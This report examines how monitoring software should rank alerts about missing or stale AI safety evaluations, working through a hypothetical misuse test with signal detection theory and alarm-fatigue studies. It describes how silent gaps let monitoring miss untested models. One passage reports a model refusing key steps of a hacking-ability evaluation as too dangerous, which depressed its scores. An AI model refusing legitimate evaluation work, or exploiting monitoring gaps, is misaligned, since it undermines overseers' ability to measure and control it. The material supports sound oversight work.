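# How urgently monitoring systems should flag missing or outdated AI safety evaluations

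## Missing and outdated safety evaluations, and how alerts are ranked

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully or has working safeguards, which are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help from it. Organisations that run AI models commonly test them before release, and some have begun to test them afterwards too. Software can track which results have arrived and alert someone when one is missing. The urgency of that alert matters because the people who receive it usually have other alerts to answer.

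A hypothetical company runs a general-purpose chat assistant. On the first of each month, a program sends the assistant's model 500 requests for help with fraud, malware and other misuse, and counts how many the model fulfils. The company tolerates up to ten. The count on 1 June is four, and the company updates the model on 24 June. The misuse test does not run on 1 July, and the next morning the operations team receives an alert that the current model has no misuse result. The two people on duty already have forty other alerts in their queue. Thirty-one concern slow or failed responses, six concern spending, and three report conversations in which a user seems to have obtained working malicious code.

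The three alerts about malicious code are hazard alerts, which flag a result or event that itself suggests harm. The new line is a gap alert, which means only that a required safety result is missing or outdated.

### Missing, stale and failed

A result is missing when a required safety evaluation never ran, failed to finish or did not reach the people who need it. The result of July's misuse test is missing, for example. A stale result exists but may no longer describe the model, its tools, its users or its threats. June's count of four became stale on 24 June, when the company changed the model it described.

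Whether an evaluation is outdated depends on what has changed since it was run, and its age is only a rough guide to that. A model update, a revised prompt or a new type of request reopens the claims it affects, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), and evidence about an earlier model does not carry over by default. Testers can still reuse whatever the change left alone, such as task definitions and scoring rules. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds retraining, refreshed data and new tools to the changes that can invalidate old evidence, and calls for timestamps and links to earlier versions. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that a dated result remains evidence about the system that was tested, and that the number of days since the test does not imply a fixed penalty. June's result of four out of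 500 is still true of the June model, but the company has no particular reason to believe it of the July model.

Nobody can tell that an evaluation result is outdated without knowing what was tested. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, therefore recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings with each log. The guidance mostly covers tests of ability and leaves out tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, both of which this report counts as safety evaluations. Outsiders often need the same information. The audit questions in *Silent Updates* (2026) include whether anyone can match a deployed model to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats that evaluation after an update.

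A failed test is different from a missing one. If the program had run on 1 July and counted sixty fulfilled requests, the company would have a bad result, and the alert in the queue would be a hazard alert. Computer security has distinguished failed checks from missing results for years. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, a US standard for automated checks of computer settings, reserves "fail" for a system that did not meet the rule. It has separate values for a check that could not finish ("error"), one whose output the tool could not interpret ("unknown"), one that the tool never evaluated ("notchecked") and one that nobody selected ("notselected"). If a report groups all of these as "not passed", its reader can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the test script broke.

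AI testing software makes a similar distinction. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the testing software Inspect, tells users to check whether a run is marked as started, successful, failed with an error or cancelled before they read any scores. The "success" label can mislead because it means that the run finished. A run in which the model fulfilled all 500 misuse requests would also be marked successful.

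### Four ways to end up with nothing

On the morning of 2 July, the team sees that a number is missing. This could have happened in at least four ways.

A safety evaluation may be missing because nobody scheduled it. For example, an update may have given the model a new name while the monthly job stayed attached to the old one. The test may also have started and then crashed because of a network fault or a limit on how many requests the model would accept. GitLab, a company that makes software for developers, uses separate alerts for jobs that never start and jobs that start but do not finish in the expected time.

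A third possibility is that the test finished but its result went missing. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reported that practitioners struggle with logs scattered across different parts of a system. One team can therefore have a stored result that doesn't appear on another team's screen.

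In the fourth history, somebody has the result and is withholding it. Participants in the same workshops spoke of organisations with reasons to withhold information that is useful to the public but unfavourable to themselves. Unlike the other histories, this one suggests that the result is bad, because people are more likely to withhold a bad result than a good one. A crash caused by a network fault, for example, is unrelated to how the model treats misuse requests, but it produces the same alert as a withheld result.

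An alert for missing evaluations will not catch a test that finished and produced a score but measured the wrong thing. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of hacking ability with 40 challenges, each attempted ten times. No scores were missing, but they were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the model had in several cases refused to carry out key steps, calling them too dangerous, so the low scores partly reflected refusal rather than inability.

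### From result to person

A monitoring pipeline is a chain of software that collects test results as they come in and compares them with the organisation's requirements. When the two don't match, it raises an alert, assigns it a priority, and sends it to the person who acts on it.

A rule that only checks whether a result exceeds a limit will not raise an alert when the result is missing. For example, if the rule for the misuse test is to raise an alert when the count exceeds ten, it raises none on 1 July, because there is no count. Grafana, which makes widely used monitoring software, calls this a silent failure. Its example is a rule that fires when a website's response time in any region exceeds two seconds. If one region stops sending data, the rule does not fire for that region. If an alert is already active for a region whose data disappears while another's continues, Grafana's software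 waits two checking intervals, returns the alert to normal and sends a notice that the problem is resolved. Monitoring systems can catch these gaps by keeping a list of the results that should exist and comparing the results received against it, as the invented company does.

Monitoring software also needs a rule for missing data. Grafana's *No Data and Error states* distinguishes a query that ran but returned nothing from a query that failed. When a query returns nothing, users can have Grafana raise a distinct alert (the default), treat the result as though the limit had been crossed, treat it as normal, or keep the previous state. With the last option, June's pass would carry forward into July. AI developers sometimes carry results forward deliberately. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds, which give early warning for each critical capability level,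 a level of ability the company treats as potentially dangerous. If a tested model does not reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular testing interval do not reach the critical level either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks reviewers to obtain a justification for this practice.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by engineers who run the company's services, sorts alerts by where they go. A page is a high-priority alert that interrupts a person immediately, while a ticket waits in a queue for routine work. The engineers use pages sparingly because they think a person can respond with real urgency only a few times a day, and because people who receive too many begin to skim or ignore them.

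A gate is an automatic rule that blocks or limits a model until a required result exists, without interrupting anyone. Software developers use gates every day. On GitHub, the code-hosting service, a project can refuse any change to its code until certain checks pass. But GitHub treats two nearly identical kinds of missing result in opposite ways. *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not block the change, even if the project made that job compulsory. *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that if the whole workflow is skipped, its checks stay pending and the change cannot proceed. GitHub is stricter about outdated results, since checks on an earlier version of the code do not satisfy the requirement for the latest one.

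### An alert that is right and still hard to rank

Most arguments about alerts concern false alarms, which report a condition that doesn't exist, but gap alerts are seldom false. The software compares a list with a record, and if the record has no July result, then the result is missing, whatever the reason. The mistakes that do happen are bookkeeping errors, such as a list that still names a model the company has retired.

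A gap alert does not establish whether the model is dangerous. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* makes the general point that thin evidence does not imply that a system is unreliable, only that a broader claim about it lacks support. The updated assistant may refuse misuse requests better than the old one did, or it may fulfil half of them. Gap alerts can therefore be correct every time even if the reruns they prompt find nothing wrong month after month.

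Non-actionable alerts are correct but call for no action, so they need a different remedy from false alarms. Better detection reduces false alarms but not these. Google's engineers describe a case from Bigtable, the company's internal database service. The monitoring system paged staff whenever average performance missed its target. The pages were accurate, but many were not urgent, and staff gave those a rote response or none. The team spent so long sorting pages that it often overlooked the problems that did affect users. It recovered by temporarily relaxing the target, turning off email alerts and repairing the underlying faults.

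The July alert differs somewhat from those because the test does need to be run. It is a separate question whether it must be run now and whether a person must do it. When someone proposes a page, Google's engineers ask whether the action could wait until morning and whether software could safely take it, and they would not page anyone for a response that could be automated. Rerunning a crashed test is often nearly that routine. UK AISI's software has a command that resumes an interrupted run and keeps the finished parts. But if the rerun also crashes, or if nobody can explain why the test stopped, the work requires judgement.

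Existing advice on scheduled jobs leans towards patience. Prometheus' *Alerting*, guidance for users of another monitoring program, recommends paging someone only when a job has not succeeded recently enough and users will notice the consequences. The threshold should allow time for at least two full runs, so a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour gets about ten hours. Applied to a monthly misuse test, this rule would leave the updated assistant untested for roughly two months before anyone was paged. *Alerting* recommends running a job more often if a single failure is intolerable. It also recommends alerts on the monitoring equipment itself, which arguably includes safety evaluations. The requirement that users notice the consequences fits safety evaluations badly, because the first users to notice a weakened safeguard may be the ones exploiting it.

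### Four possible answers

The company could settle the matter in any of four ways.

The monitoring system could file a ticket for every missing safety result. The missing July test would then wait in the routine queue while the two people on duty dealt with the malicious code. It could instead page someone every time, interrupting them as a hazard alert would, whatever the test or model. It could also raise the priority with the stakes and with how long the result has been overdue. For example, it might file a ticket on 2 July and page someone after a week, with a shorter wait here because the model has just changed and the test concerns misuse. Or it could replace the alert with a gate. The 24 June update would then have reached users only after the misuse test had run on it, or the assistant would have switched to a restricted mode on 1 July until a result arrived.

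The last two can overlap with a proposal in *R-BED* (2026), in which each approval of an AI system carries an expiry date, a set of conditions that would invalidate it and a monitoring plan. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues analysed said there were no standards for monitoring deployed AI, and that it was unclear what anyone planned to do after detecting an anomaly. The open questions in NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, include how often to monitor and whether that should depend on risk.

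Much of the evidence therefore has to come from fields with longer experience of alarms. Decision theory can show how to set an alert threshold from the harm of a missed danger, the burden of an interruption and the base rate (how often the danger is present before any alert is considered), but those values have to come from elsewhere. Laboratory experiments can isolate alarm fatigue, the slower or weaker response of people exposed to many false or non-actionable alerts, and can test whether people notice missing information, but the participants are usually volunteers with little at stake.

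Hospital records come from staff treating patients, and they include technical alarms, which closely resemble gap alerts because a monitor raises them about its own signal, such as when an electrode detaches, rather than about the patient. Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks, have tools and queues more like those of the invented company's operations team, but part of what is known about them comes from surveys of analysts. Investigators write accident reports about disasters, so the reports show what a gap can hide but not how often a similar gap did no harm. Written rules from regulated industries set how long a machine can keep running with an overdue test, which is evidence of experienced people's judgement more than of results. Only the record of deployed AI models can show how often safety results are missing or outdated in practice,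 and for which of the four reasons.

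## What signal detection theory says about alerting on a missing test

Signal detection theory is a mathematical method for choosing between two actions when the evidence is ambiguous. It began with radar in the Second World War, and psychologists, doctors and security staff have since applied it to many other alarms. For the missing July misuse test, it gives a rule for when the gap alert should interrupt someone. To use the rule, the company has to estimate how likely the assistant is to be dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

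### Four outcomes and one threshold

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that often comes with high eye pressure. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at every reading of 30 or more will catch some cases, miss others, and diagnose some healthy people with it.

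Every decision about whether to raise an alarm has one of four outcomes. If the danger is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no danger, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

In the July case, the danger is that the updated assistant gives more help with fraud and malware than the company would accept. The alarm is a page, and the alternative is a ticket. An alert about a missing test can be correct even when the assistant is safe, so "needless page" is a clearer name here than "false alarm".

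Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates danger from safety. Its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence in dangerous cases and the average in safe cases, counted in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe cases that do:

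d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If dangerous and safe cases raise alarms equally often, d′ is zero and the alarm carries no information. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) lists d′ values for established tests, including about 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test. Values of 3.0 or more are rare.

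The criterion is the amount of evidence that triggers an alarm, and people can move it without getting any better at telling danger from safety. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. Suppose doctors follow up every patient whose chance of cancer exceeds 5%. They find 80 of every 100 cancers and raise false alarms for 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they lower the criterion to 2%, they find 95 of every 100 cancers but raise false alarms for 50 of every 100 women without cancer. d′ barely changes, from about 1.7 to 1.6, so the doctors find 15 more cancers by accepting 30 more false alarms.

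Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) multiply the value of each of the four outcomes by its probability and add the results to get a criterion's expected value. The best criterion has the highest expected value.

The rule for finding it comes from comparing two expected losses. A ticket loses the cost of a missed danger, multiplied by the chance that the assistant is dangerous. A page loses the cost of a needless page, multiplied by the chance that the assistant is safe. Paging is better when the ticket's expected loss is larger. That happens when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a dangerous assistant as from a safe one, where

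β = (chance of safety ÷ chance of danger) × (cost of a needless page ÷ cost of a missed danger)

The formula uses the probabilities from before the evidence arrived. β is higher when the danger is rarer, so the company should require stronger evidence before paging anyone. It is lower when missing the danger would do more harm.

The same rule is simpler once the company has taken the evidence into account. It should page someone when the probability of danger exceeds the harm of a needless page divided by the sum of the harms from a needless page and a missed danger. The rule doesn't determine how large those harms are. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable balance between the two errors a subjective value judgement, which suggests that the engineers who configure the alerts should not make it alone.

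A company with more than two possible responses can have more than one threshold. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds on the same probability scale when the available actions are graded. A ticket causes little disruption and could have a very low threshold, while a restricted mode that inconveniences every user would need a higher threshold than paging someone.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are needless

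Setting the threshold requires the base rate as well as values, because β depends on both. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make this point about scientists who adjust how much evidence they demand according to the harm an error would do to society. Those scientists cannot work out how much to adjust without knowing how common the thing they are looking for is.

People tend to neglect base rates. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also about 10,000 who are healthy.

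Axelsson then applies the same calculation to software that looks for break-ins on a small computer network. The network produces a million log records a day. It suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are signs of an attack. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

share of real alarms = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

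Harmless records outnumber intrusion records by about 50,000 to one, so the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. If the software catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% are real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected that someone who received such alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

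*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still names this problem as a main cause of alarm fatigue. It cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

The same arithmetic applies to alerts about missing tests, even if the test records are accurate. If one untested assistant in a hundred is dangerous, then paging someone about every untested assistant is needless 99 times in a hundred.

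### What a gap reveals about danger

A missing test is evidence that a model is dangerous only if tests are more likely to be missing for dangerous models than for safe ones. In *Good News and Bad News*, an economic analysis of how people interpret information, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. A neutral signal leaves every prior belief unchanged.

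Suppose network faults stop one misuse test in twenty, regardless of how the model would have scored. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are then both 5%, so d′ is zero, and noticing the gap doesn't change the estimated chance of danger on 2 July. The company has still lost information, because a pass would have lowered that chance.

A rushed update is different because it may have weakened the assistant's safeguards, which would raise the chance of danger even if the test had been missing for an innocent reason. Haste can also cause both the missing test and the danger, because a team that skips the misuse test to meet a deadline may have skipped other checks too. In that case, missing tests are more common among dangerous updates than among careful ones.

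A withheld result may be even worse. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why with an example about boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside but says nothing. A buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Sellers who understand this do best to disclose the exact number.

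Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. Buyers treat anything he withholds as unfavourable. A salesman can always prove the whole truth, so he hides some of it only if buyers will then rate the product at least as highly as it deserves. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so they cannot overrate some products without underrating others. Since no salesman would let his product be underrated, no product is overrated either, and concealment gains nothing.

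By this reasoning, if the team that trained the model has July's misuse test count and will not share it, the operations team should assume the worst count consistent with what it has heard. If it has heard nothing, it should assume 500 out of 500.

However, the conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In Grossman's example, the seller knows the number of apples, and the buyers know that the seller knows. The seller cannot lie, because buyers can check any statement afterwards at no cost, and making a statement is free. Milgrom also assumes that buyers can detect when a salesman is holding something back. He mentions the case where they cannot tell how much the salesman knows, but does not analyse it.

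Gap alerts usually fall into that unanalysed case, because the operations team can't tell a crash from a withheld result. Disclosure may also be harmful, for example if the result describes a weakness that attackers could exploit. And the argument assumes that people notice silence and interpret it correctly, which experimenters have tested.

### A page or a ticket for the July test

The numbers in the following calculations are illustrative. Nobody measured them, and their purpose is to show how the answer depends on them.

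Suppose a needless page does 1 unit of harm, counting the interruption and the time spent on it. If the assistant is dangerous, sending a ticket instead of a page delays the discovery by a week, which does 50 units of harm. The company should then page someone when the chance of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

Suppose also that the chance of danger is 1% before anyone considers the update or the gap. If a network fault stopped the test, the gap isn't evidence of danger or safety, so the chance stays at 1%. A ticket has an expected loss of 0.5 units (1% of 50) and a page 0.99 units (99% of 1), so the gap alert should be a ticket. β is 99 ÷ 50, or 1.98, so a page would be worthwhile only if the evidence were about twice as likely to come from a dangerous assistant as from a safe one.

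The 24 June update could supply that evidence. If updates of this kind multiply the odds of danger by five, the odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, and the probability of danger rises to 4.8%. A ticket would then have an expected loss of 2.4 units, compared with 0.95 for a page. The alert should therefore be a page, which reduces the expected loss by about 1.45 units.

In about 95 of every 100 such pages, the assistant would still turn out to be safe. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story on an online forum, describes this situation. A boy warns his village of a 5% chance of a wolf, no wolf appears, and the villagers call him an alarmist. His warnings can be worth giving even though nothing usually happens, because a wasted trip does much less harm than a wolf among the sheep.

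A failed test would be much stronger evidence of a problem than a missing one. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes an imaginary cargo scanner that flags 90% of dangerous items and 5% of harmless ones. Its d′ is about 2.9, higher than that of most real diagnostic tests. If 100 of 10,100 items are dangerous, the scanner flags 90 of those and 500 harmless ones, so only 15% of its alarms are real.

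If the misuse test were equally accurate, a failure would raise the chance of danger from 1% to about 15% before the update, and from 4.8% to 48% after it. Ignoring a failure on the updated assistant for a week would have an expected loss of about 24 units, ten times that of ignoring the missing test. On these numbers, both alerts qualify as pages, but the hazard alert should come first.

Suppose that the test is as accurate as before, that one test in twenty crashes, and that somebody hides half of the failing results from the tests that finish. A dangerous assistant then has a 48% chance of producing a gap, and a safe one has a 7% chance. A gap therefore raises the chance that the assistant is dangerous from 1% to about 6%, even without an update. This is well short of the apple buyer's certainty, because many gaps are still crashes.

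With the same rate of crashes, a missing test justifies a page even if people hide only about one failure in fifteen, because the chance of danger then reaches the 2% threshold. More reliable testing equipment would make gaps rarer and stronger evidence of danger. If one test in a hundred crashed and people still hid half of the failures, a gap would raise the chance of danger to about 12%. If tests never crashed, every gap would be a hidden failure, and the chance would be 15%, the same as after a visible failure.

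The assumed week of delay matters as much as the probabilities. If the operations team usually handles its tickets by the next day, a ticket delays discovering a danger by one day instead of seven. The harm from a miss falls from 50 units to about 7, and the threshold for paging someone rises to about 12%. Even the gap on the updated assistant would then warrant a ticket rather than a page. A company that wants fewer pages could start by clearing its ticket queue faster.

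### How urgency grows as a result ages

The fixed 1% takes no account of results going stale. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that a pass leaves no danger at all, and that each following week brings a 0.5% chance that the assistant has become dangerous. After n weeks the chance of danger is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance of danger is 1.0% after two weeks and just under 2.0% after four, when it crosses the threshold. A missing result therefore starts as a ticket and becomes a page after about four weeks without a successful test. If the last pass had left a 1% chance of danger instead of none, the wait would be about two weeks.

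The chance of danger builds from the last successful test, not from the missed one. June's misuse test ran on 1 June, so by 1 July the chance was already 2.1%. On these numbers, a monthly test leaves no time to wait after a missed run, so the company should page someone immediately, even without an update. More frequent testing makes each gap less urgent. If the company ran the test weekly, three runs in a row could fail before the chance of danger reached the threshold, and a ticket would be enough until then.

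In practice, results age less smoothly than this, because an update can invalidate one in a day. The 24 June update is better treated as a jump in the odds, as in the earlier calculation, than as three more weeks of ageing.

### When gap pages crowd out hazard alerts

The calculations so far cover each page in isolation, but the same people also answer hazard alerts. If frequent needless pages make them slower or less thorough, each page takes up their time and also worsens their response to later alerts.

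Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add this effect to a standard model of weather warnings. In the standard model, a forecaster should warn whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss from not acting. In their example from Aesop's fable, six villagers lose $60 by leaving their work for an hour, and a wolf that kills three sheep costs $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be needless.

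If people comply less often when more of the warnings prove needless, the best threshold rises above the simple ratio of cost to loss, sometimes far above it. In one case, acting costs 1% of the possible loss and users are slightly intolerant of needless warnings. The best threshold is then about 30% instead of 1%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half. But when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because those users respond only to near-certain warnings. Roulston and Smith warn that the relationship between needless warnings and compliance is poorly understood.

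A similar calculation for the company shows that missed hazard alerts can outweigh the benefit of paging. Suppose the company has ten gap alerts like the one on the updated assistant, each with a 4.8% chance of danger. Paging someone for all ten gains about 14.5 units. Suppose also that the team receives ten hazard alerts about real dangers in the same period, and the extra pages reduce the share it responds to from 95% to 90%. The team then misses an average of 0.5 more dangers, which loses 25 units and leaves the company about 10.5 units worse off overall.

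This result depends on how many dangers are found and missed, so no estimate of the harm would reverse it, provided that a danger does the same harm whichever alert reveals it. The ten gap pages uncover 0.48 dangers on average, while the weaker response causes 0.5 to be missed. If each missed danger did 500 units of harm instead of 50, the pages would gain about 231 units and lose 250.

The gap pages break even if the response rate falls by 2.9 percentage points. With only three real hazard alerts in the period, the loss would be 7.5 units and the gap pages would be worthwhile again. The company can also count crowding as an additional loss of 2.5 units on every page. The threshold then rises from 2% to about 7%, and the gap on the updated assistant again warrants only a ticket.

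### Running the test before paging anyone

These calculations compare a page with a ticket, but software can often rerun a missing test without paging anyone.

Cazares recommends a similar arrangement for threat detectors that raise too many false alarms. A second, more accurate scanner examines the 590 items that the first one flagged. It flags 108 of them, of which 88 are dangerous. The share of real alarms rises from 15% to 81%, but the system misses two more of the 100 dangerous items.

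The company can use the gap alert as a low-effort first stage and an automatic rerun of the test as the second. If the test is as accurate as the imaginary cargo scanner, ten gaps on updated assistants would lead to about one failed rerun on average, so the company would send about one page instead of ten. Nearly half of those pages would concern a real danger. The harm from crowding would also fall by about nine-tenths if it is proportional to the number of pages.

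An automatic rerun has this advantage however likely a danger is and however harmful it would be to miss one. The software would run the same test as a person answering the page, detect the same dangers and use the same computing time, but it would interrupt someone only if the test failed. The advantage depends on the rerun starting promptly and finishing. If the rerun crashes too, or if somebody is withholding the result, a person has to investigate, and the earlier comparison of a page with a ticket applies again.

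### Which conclusions survive a tenfold error

The 1% chance of danger is probably the least reliable number in the example. A company could estimate it from its own records by counting how often a rerun after a gap finds a danger. But to be 95% confident that the chance is below the 2% threshold, it would need about 150 reruns in a row that find no danger. At one missing test a month, that would take more than twelve years, and the company's models would have changed many times by then.

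The harm from a missed danger is hard to estimate for a different reason. It is an average over many possible outcomes, and rare catastrophes can account for most of it. Suppose that 99 in every 100 missed dangers do 10 units of harm and the other, a catastrophe, does 4,000. The average is about 50, and four-fifths of it comes from the catastrophe. If catastrophes were ten times rarer, the average would fall to 14 and the threshold for a page would rise to nearly 7%. If they were ten times more common, the average would be 409 and the threshold about 0.24%, so a plain gap with a 1% chance of danger would justify a page. The company has probably seen too few catastrophes to know which rate is right.

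The table shows the effect of a tenfold error in either number. It leaves out crowding and automatic reruns. A "plain gap" is one with no update and an innocent cause. The chance in brackets applies after an update that multiplies the odds of danger by five.

| Chance of danger | Missed danger costs 5 (page above 17%) | Missed danger costs 50 (page above 2%) | Missed danger costs 500 (page above 0.2%) |
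|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (0.5% after the update) | Ticket for both | Ticket for both | Ticket for a plain gap, page after an update |
| 1% (4.8% after the update) | Ticket for both | Ticket for a plain gap, page after an update | Page for both |
| 10% (36% after the update) | Ticket for a plain gap, page after an update | Page for both | Page for both |

The original answer, a ticket for the plain gap and a page after the update, appears in only three of the nine cells. One is the centre, and in the other two a tenfold change in the chance of danger cancels a tenfold change in the cost. Because a tenfold error in either one alone would make the company page for everything or for nothing, the 2% threshold is a poor number to write into a policy.

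The order of the alerts is much more stable. In every cell, an update that weakens safeguards makes a gap more urgent, although gaps with and without the update may fall on the same side of the threshold. A failed test is always more urgent than a plain gap on the same model, because the failure is evidence of danger and the plain gap is neutral. Suspected concealment also makes a gap more urgent, but never more urgent than the failure it might be hiding. However, the factor of five for the update is a guess, and an update that repairs a safeguard would make danger less likely.

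The case for running the test automatically first is even more stable, because it depends on neither the chance of danger nor the harm from a miss. The crowding result holds however much harm a danger would cause, but not under a tenfold change in the other inputs. If the response to hazard alerts fell by half a percentage point instead of five, the ten gap pages would gain 14.5 units and lose only 2.5. Their gains would also far exceed their losses if the initial chance of danger were 10%.

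The four-week wait is the least reliable of these results. If the weekly chance of new danger were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the company could wait about nine months before paging anyone. If it were 5%, the company could wait less than three days. In every case, a missing test result becomes more urgent with time, and sooner for a model that changes quickly.

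## Experiments on how people respond to alarms and to missing information

The crowding calculation assumed, using invented figures, that ten extra gap pages would cut the team's response rate to real hazard alerts from 95% to 90%. Psychologists have studied such effects in the laboratory for decades. They usually give volunteers a computer task that keeps them busy, add an alarm that is sometimes wrong, and record how often and how quickly people respond to it.

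### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people tend to answer later alarms slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) credits the idea to Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry-wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* and lists several later experiments that found the same effect.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

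Matching one's response rate to the share of alarms that are true causes avoidable errors. If 75% of alarms are true and nobody can tell which, someone who answers all of them responds correctly 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% is correct only 62.5% of the time. Matching is worse when dangers are rare. If one gap alert in 20 reveals a danger, someone who matches would leave 19 of every 20 alerts unanswered and so miss nearly all of the dangers. People may be more forgiving of gap alerts, which are correct even when they reveal no danger, but none of these experiments tested that.

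The alarms also came in three levels of urgency, with matching colours and cockpit sounds. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. Marking a gap alert "urgent" would probably do little to make people respond if such alerts rarely turned out to matter.

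*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people respond to warnings. Participants earned bonuses and penalties for how accurately they kept a cursor on a target and how quickly they answered warnings. The experimenters varied the share of warnings that were real, called the positive predictive value. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were real, and slow when only 25% were.

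Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal given the experiment's bonuses and penalties. People who respond slowly to unreliable warnings are therefore not always being careless, and telling them to try harder may not help. If the company's staff behaved like these participants, they would respond quickly to a failed misuse test on the updated assistant (a 48% chance of danger in the earlier example) and slowly to a missing one (4.8%). The probability at which they switched from slow to quick responses would depend on how much an interruption disrupted their work.

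### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is staying calm when it is silent. In principle the two should be independent, because false alarms are a reason to comply less and missed dangers are a reason to rely less.

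Reliance makes a silent gap dangerous. If the company had no gap alerts, a team that had learned to rely on its software would take the silence on 1 July as a pass, and the software's good record would make this mistake more likely. A gap alert gives the team something to act on, so the company depends on compliance instead of reliance. If people have stopped answering gap alerts, the alerts help very little.

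Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms damage both compliance and reliance. They had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

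False alarms damaged compliance, as expected. Students who had experienced them took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with about 0.4 seconds for those with the perfect alarm or the one that missed failures. But false alarms seem to have damaged reliance as well. The third group's alarm never missed a failure, so these students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. Their average tracking error during those silent periods was 243, compared with 98 for students with no alarm and 131 for those with a perfect one, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge anyway. Even so, they detected failures less accurately than students who had no alarm (a d′ of 2.0 compared with 3.0) and took more than twice as long.

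This result came from groups of only eight students, but *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) provides some support for it. In that experiment, 60 students saw blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and judged whether a 3 was present. Before each grid, they saw either a red cue as a warning or a green cue as an all-clear. In two of the groups, 90% of the green cues were right. Students relied on the green cues in the group where 95% of the red cues were also right, but not in the group where only 75% of the red cues were.

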